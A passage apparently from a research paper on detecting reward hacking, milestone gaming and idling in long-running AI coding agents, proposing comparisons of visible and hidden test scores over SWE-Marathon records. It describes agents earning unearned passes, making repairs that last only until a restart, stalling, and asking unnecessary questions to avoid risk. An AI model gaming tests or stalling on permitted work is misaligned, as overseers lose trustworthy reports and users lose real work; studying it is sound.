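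Milestone gaming is also hard to separate from error. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from other unearned passes, in which an agent gets credit without meeting the requirements but there is no evidence that it exploited a weakness in the grading. The repairs in *Incident-Arena* that worked only until the next restart are hard to classify for the same reason. Counting every unearned pass as hacking will overstate the rate, while requiring proof of an exploit, as the audit of Occamy did, may understate it.

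Idling is even harder to detect with a planted shortcut, because there is no forbidden file to open. The rate at which agents get stuck is at best an upper limit on how often they idle, and it misses agents that avoid risk by asking unnecessary questions.

Desai and colleagues' released records from SWE-Marathon could fill part of this gap. Researchers could rebuild the agent's files as they stood at intervals during each attempt and run both the visible and the hidden tests on them. If the visible score rose over a stretch but the hidden score didn't, the agent may have been gaming milestones. If neither score changed for a long stretch, it may have been idling or stuck. Researchers could also resume the 40 attempts labelled as early stops from where each one ended.
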